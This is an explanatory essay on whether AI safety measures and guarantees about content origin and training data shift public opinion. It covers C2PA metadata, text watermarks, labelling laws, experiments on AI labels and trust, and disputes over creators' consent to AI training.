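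Others would argue that safety measures would confirm the danger, since campaigners have to explain why an off switch is necessary, and the Engagious participants found that explanation frightening. The balanced statement about workers had a similar but milder effect. In research on precautions, the average alarm effect was small, and later studies often found none. Alarm is most damaging when few people were worried beforehand, and 56% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll were already more concerned than excited about AI. A safety measure could still introduce people to a particular danger they hadn't considered, such as AI-designed weapons. On balance, most people seem more likely to ignore the measures than to be reassured or alarmed by them.

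Neither argument settles whether governments should adopt safety measures, because the measures might prevent harm. A test that stops a company from releasing a dangerous model is worthwhile even if nobody hears about it. It could also keep public acceptance from falling by preventing an accident like the one that led to Cruise losing its permit in San Francisco, though no poll would show this effect. When voters prefer mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, a legislature has a democratic reason to pass them, even if the voters don't like AI any better afterwards.

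Judging safety measures by their effect on opinion could make AI less safe. The label in de Almeida and colleagues' experiments raised trust in hypothetical systems that no auditor had examined, while people trusted the mathematically verified adviser no more than the one with no assurance. A company that cared only about trust would pay for the label rather than have its system mathematically verified.

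## Would guarantees about the origin of AI content and training data shift opinion?

No company can yet prove that advanced AI is safe, but a company can often show where a picture came from, or which pictures it used to train a model. The first guarantee, content provenance, is information attached to an image, text or recording that shows how someone made it and whether they used AI. It is mostly for audiences who fear being fooled. The second, training-data provenance, is evidence of where a model's training material came from and whether the owners agreed to its use. It matters most to the people who made that material.

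Guarantees about content origin and training data address different concerns. Labeling a model's pictures does not help an illustrator whose drawings were used to train it without her permission, nor does licensing the training data help a voter who worries about fake videos.

### Three ways to mark AI content

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group that includes camera makers and software companies. When a program produces an image, it writes a small note into the file recording, for example, that an AI model made it. The program also calculates a short code from the image's contents and signs the note and the code with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, and if someone has altered the image since, the code no longer matches. But screenshots don't keep the note, and many websites strip it from uploaded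 files, so a missing note proves nothing about the image's origin. Even when the note is valid, it proves only who signed the file. For example, a camera will also sign a photograph of a fake picture on a screen.

A watermark is a pattern in the content itself. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the version used in its AI model, Claude. Language models write roughly a word at a time, and often several next words would do equally well, such as "overcast" or "grey" for a cold day. The model normally uses a random number to pick one, but with a watermark it uses a secret key and the few preceding words instead. Readers see ordinary prose, but someone with the key can count how often the words match the ones the key would produce.

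If a text contains 100 choices between two equally good words, someone writing without the watermark key would match it about 50 times by luck, while a watermarked text would match all 100 times. If an editor then rewrote half of those words at random, about 75 would still match, which would happen by luck in fewer than one text in a million. With only ten choices, the same editing would leave seven or eight matches, and about one ordinary text in 18 has eight or more. Watermarks therefore work badly on short or heavily rewritten passages, and on facts, where only one word is right. A test that finds no watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text, because another company's model may have written it. Finding one doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it.

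Visible labels are the only one of the three methods that people can see without a tool. But someone has to apply them honestly, and readers can misunderstand them. In 2024 Meta labelled real photographs "Made with AI" because photographers had used AI tools for small edits and their software had recorded this in the files. After complaints, Meta changed the label to "AI info". According to PPC Land, Meta has since warned that a growing number of labels could end up "overwhelming people".

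### What the law requires

| Law | In force from | Marks that software can read | Labels that people can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 (2 December for marks from systems already on the market) | Text, images, audio and video | Deepfakes, and AI text on matters of public interest unless a person takes editorial responsibility |
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Metadata in AI-generated files | AI text, images, audio and video that could confuse the public |
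| California's AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026, postponed from 1 January | Images, audio and video, from systems with over a million monthly users | Companies must offer users the option |

The EU has the broadest rules on marking AI content. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026) gives the two starting dates, and Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. About 190 organisations have signed a voluntary code that explains how to comply. The code generally requires both signed metadata and a watermark because no single technique is good enough. Free-form text can't carry metadata, so it has only a watermark, which is weaker protection than using both.

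Most readers will never run a detection tool, so a machine-readable mark will affect them only if somebody displays it. China requires platforms to check files for the metadata and label posts as AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected of being AI-generated. California will require large platforms to show provenance information from 2027. In Europe, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) quotes Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge as saying that AI companies will need to work with platforms to make the marks visible. The EU's marking rule may be widely obeyed for some time before it can affect what people think.

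### Trust in the labelled item

Experiments mostly find that visible AI labels lower trust a little. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling headlines as AI-generated made them seem less accurate and made people less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. Labelling a headline as false had about three times the effect.

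A second experiment helps explain why. Altay and Gilardi gave some participants a definition of "AI-generated". According to The Decoder, those told that AI had only improved the clarity and style were no more sceptical than usual. Those told that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article were more sceptical, and so were those given no definition. Without a definition, readers seem to assume that AI did everything, so the label makes them as sceptical of a newspaper that uses AI to tidy its sentences as of one that has replaced its reporters.

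The person who discloses can lose trust too. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on people who admitted using AI at work. University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* gives three of the results: trust was 16% lower among students whose professor used AI for grading, 18% lower among investors in firms whose advertisements disclosed AI use, and 20% lower among clients of graphic designers who disclosed it. If these are differences in average ratings, the percentages depend on where the scale starts, as with the 19% figure from Vermont. But trust was lower whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and even frequent AI users trusted the discloser less.

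Schilke and Reimann also found that people lose more trust if somebody else exposes their AI use than if they admit it themselves. Suppose a designer would lose 20% of a client's trust by admitting it and 40% by being exposed. If trust is all she cares about, she does better by keeping quiet unless the chance of exposure is above 50%. Watermarks and free detection tools would raise that chance, so they could make people more honest about using AI even though admitting it would still lose them some trust.

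In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. The labels made no detectable difference to this shift, although 92% of the people who saw one believed the label.

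A likely reason for the difference is that readers can weigh an argument themselves but have to take a headline on trust. The experiment also presented its AI as an "expert", which may have reassured people. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, notes that the data are from 2024, so people might respond differently now. The result is still discouraging for anyone who hopes that labels will protect voters from AI propaganda.

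Where the penalty exists, it is sometimes small. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), participants rated their trust in health information 4.04 out of 5 when they thought it came from a professional and 3.82 when they thought it came from AI. The penalty also depends on what other content people think they are seeing. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Calling a profile AI-written lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of AI and human writing, which most websites now contain.

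Giving a reason for using AI may help a little. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites research by Li and Lu in which readers reacted better to AI-generated news images when the publisher said it used them to protect someone's privacy than when it said it used them to save money. Even then, readers trusted the publisher less than if it had used a photograph. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that the amount of detail in a disclosure also matters, and that some disclosures of AI use in news writing don't lower trust.

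### Trust in everything else

Labels can also change how people see unlabelled content. When platforms put warnings on some disputed posts, people find the posts without warnings more credible, which researchers call the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence* adds that explaining the labelling policy doesn't remove this effect. *Unspectacular Feed* describes a similar result, in which labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with those images, but more likely to believe false claims illustrated with images made by people. The labels also made people doubt true claims illustrated with AI images.

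When a website labels AI images, it is reasonable to trust the unlabelled ones somewhat more, but how much more depends on how complete the labelling is. Suppose 40 of every 100 images on the site are AI-made. If labels cover 36 of the 40, only 4 of the 64 unlabelled images are AI-made, or about 6%. If labels cover only 20, then 20 of the 80 unlabelled images are AI-made, or 25%. A reader who assumes the labels are nearly complete when they cover only half of the AI images will be fooled more easily. People who want to deceive have the strongest motive to remove labels, so the AI images that matter most will probably be the unlabelled ones.

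The Debrief reports that an AI label made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible. Altay and Gilardi found that labels made both true and false headlines less credible, so the effect on misinformation may depend on the material or the audience. Gilardi told the news agency Keystone-SDA that it would make more sense to separate problematic content from unproblematic content than AI content from the rest, according to The Swiss Times' *People distrust AI-generated headlines*. Research reviewed in *Unspectacular Feed* offers some support for this. Labels that stated only that AI had made a post hardly changed whether people intended to engage with it, while labels about potential harm were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation.

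### Watermarks and the people who already used AI

These experiments measure belief, trust or willingness to share, not whether people accept AI more when its output is marked. The best evidence on that question is about existing users of one product.

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that Claude would watermark its text worldwide to comply with EU rules. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* reports that dozens of people posted on X that they had cancelled their subscriptions because of the watermark. Anthropic said cancellations had not risen overall. We would expect that even if every post was true, because a few dozen customers are a tiny share of its users.

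One of them, Arturo Villarroya, works in public policy and paid at least $100 a month. According to a Chinese account of his interview with Business Insider, 凤凰网's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), he feared that the mark would remain on his own writing after Claude had only translated it or checked the spelling, which could cause trouble where employers or universities restrict AI. Anthropic says that translations do carry the watermark, because Claude chooses every word, but that light proofreading leaves little or no trace. Marking translations goes beyond the EU's final guidelines, which don't require it.

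Others objected in principle. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, argues that a writing tool should not give up any clarity or quality to hide clues about where the text came from. Anthropic replies that it found no effect on quality, and that Google DeepMind saw no significant difference in users' ratings when it tested the same technique on real traffic. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code, told Euractiv that quality suffers only in very short texts, below about 150 words. These answers should reassure people who worry about bad prose, but they are less useful to people who dislike a company choosing words for any purpose other than writing well.

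The watermark was meant for audiences, but the complaints came from customers who had been content before. The formula in the opening section subtracts this kind of loss of existing supporters, though here the cause was annoyance and exposure, not alarm about danger. The loss seems small, but so far nobody has shown a gain to weigh against it.

Labels on AI content could help people avoid it or make them more comfortable with it, as GMO labels might have done for food. Avoidance looks more likely, because the people asking for labels on AI music mostly describe using them to choose something else. In November 2025 the music service Deezer published an Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, in which 97% failed to distinguish fully AI-generated songs from songs by people. Eighty percent wanted labels on AI songs, 45% wanted to be able to filter them out, and 40% said they would skip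 them. Fewer would probably skip them in practice, just as shoppers in Vermont largely ignored the GMO label.

### Asking permission to train

Companies and lawmakers have tried three responses to the complaint that AI models learn from people's work without permission. A company can license the work in advance, usually for money, let owners opt out, or pay afterwards, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books.

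An opt-out usually relies on robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner asks automated programs called crawlers not to copy its pages. Uuk describes a separate EU code for makers of general-purpose AI, whose signatories commit to publishing which crawlers they use and notifying rights holders of changes. But a crawler that obeys the file on an illustrator's website can still find her drawings on someone else's, and the file has no effect on models trained before she wrote it.

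Creators strongly prefer licences to an opt-out. When the British government consulted on copyright and AI in 2024 and 2025, it favoured letting companies train on published work unless the owner opted out. In the online questionnaire, 88% of respondents wanted companies to need a licence in every case, and 3% backed the government's plan. Artists' organisations had urged their members to respond, so the figures don't represent the public, but they suggest that an opt-out would satisfy few of the people who feel most strongly.

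None of these answers shows that a licence would make creators accept the result. *Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (2024), a survey of 459 artists by Lovato and colleagues, found that most wanted AI developers to disclose the art they train on, and many also worried about jobs and about who profits. The Deezer survey found similar concerns among audiences, with 65% thinking companies should not be allowed to train AI on copyrighted music and 70% thinking fully AI-generated music threatened musicians' livelihoods. At least 35% must have held both views, more than half of those who objected to the training. A licence would not be enough to win over anyone in that group who would oppose AI music over livelihoods alone.

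### What happened when companies had permission

Adobe is the clearest case of a company that tried to answer the complaint about training data. It released its image generator, Firefly, in March 2023 and said it had trained the model on licensed pictures from its own library, Adobe Stock, along with openly licensed images and work out of copyright. Some of the photographers and illustrators who supply Adobe Stock objected anyway. They had accepted its terms years earlier, without image generators in mind, and the new product would compete with their pictures. Adobe began paying them bonuses that September. In April 2024, Bloomberg reported that about 5% of the training images had been made by AI generators, including Midjourney, which artists were suing for using their work without permission.

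Adobe's contributors had consented on paper, but they complained partly that this was not real consent. A licence that people sign knowing how their work will be used would answer that complaint, but Bloomberg's report raises the separate problem of whether people believe what a company says about its training data. Outsiders can't inspect the data, so they have to rely on the company or an auditor. Fairly Trained, a non-profit founded in 2024, certifies companies that have permission for what they train on. Its founder, the composer Ed Newton-Rex, had resigned from the AI company Stability AI because it trained on copyrighted work without permission. He supports generative AI that pays for its material, so consent is the decisive concern for him.

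Guarantees of consent don't satisfy everyone. In January 2024 the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA made a deal with Replica Studios that let performers license AI copies of their voices for video games. The deal required their consent and let them refuse further uses in new work. Prominent voice actors attacked it the day it was announced. Steve Blum, who earned his living largely from games, wrote that "nobody in our community approved this that I know of". His complaint was partly about consent, since the union had agreed on the actors' behalf. But even if every license is voluntary, an actor who never licenses her voice still has to compete with copies of other actors' voices.

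An actor's consent did not prevent a labour dispute when the video game *Fortnite* added an AI version of Darth Vader in May 2025. James Earl Jones, who voiced the character in the *Star Wars* films, had agreed to the use of his voice before he died, and his family approved. SAG-AFTRA said it supported the right of performers and their estates to license such copies. But it filed a complaint with the US labour regulator because the company had not bargained with the union before replacing work that living actors did imitating Vader's voice.

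Paying people for the use of their work in AI training can answer a fear of losing their jobs only if the payment is large enough to replace their income. In late 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 each to let an AI company train on their books for three years. Daniel Kibblesmith, who had written a children's book, publicly refused. He said he would do it for enough money never to have to work again, because he thought the technology was meant to replace him. By that standard the offer was far too low, and a better-drafted licence would not have changed his answer.

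### The wish for a human author

Some people object to AI content because they want a person to have made it, and licensing the training data doesn't change that. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reviews research in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when they thought AI had made them. The difference can't come from quality, and the researchers gave participants no reason to think anyone's work had been stolen. A few may have assumed it had, though, since many people associate AI art with copying.

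A simple experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could show everyone the same picture and tell one group that a person made it, a second that AI made it, and a third that AI made it after training only on work by artists who had agreed and been paid. If the third group's ratings were close to the first's, consent would explain most of the penalty, and if they were close to the second's, the wish for a human author would explain most of it. Nobody seems to have run this test on a large sample, so we can only guess how much of the audience licensing could win over.

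Content provenance should give audiences more control over what they see, provided that most AI content is labeled and platforms display the labels. It will probably lower trust slightly in labeled items, and there is little reason to expect it to make people like AI more. Training-data provenance should matter more to creators, some of whom will license their work and stop campaigning or suing. It may also raise acceptance as measured by purchases, because businesses have their own reasons to prefer licensed models. Adobe, for example, promises to defend corporate customers against copyright claims over Firefly's images. A publisher could switch to Firefly for that reason alone, even if its illustrators and readers still objected to AI covers.
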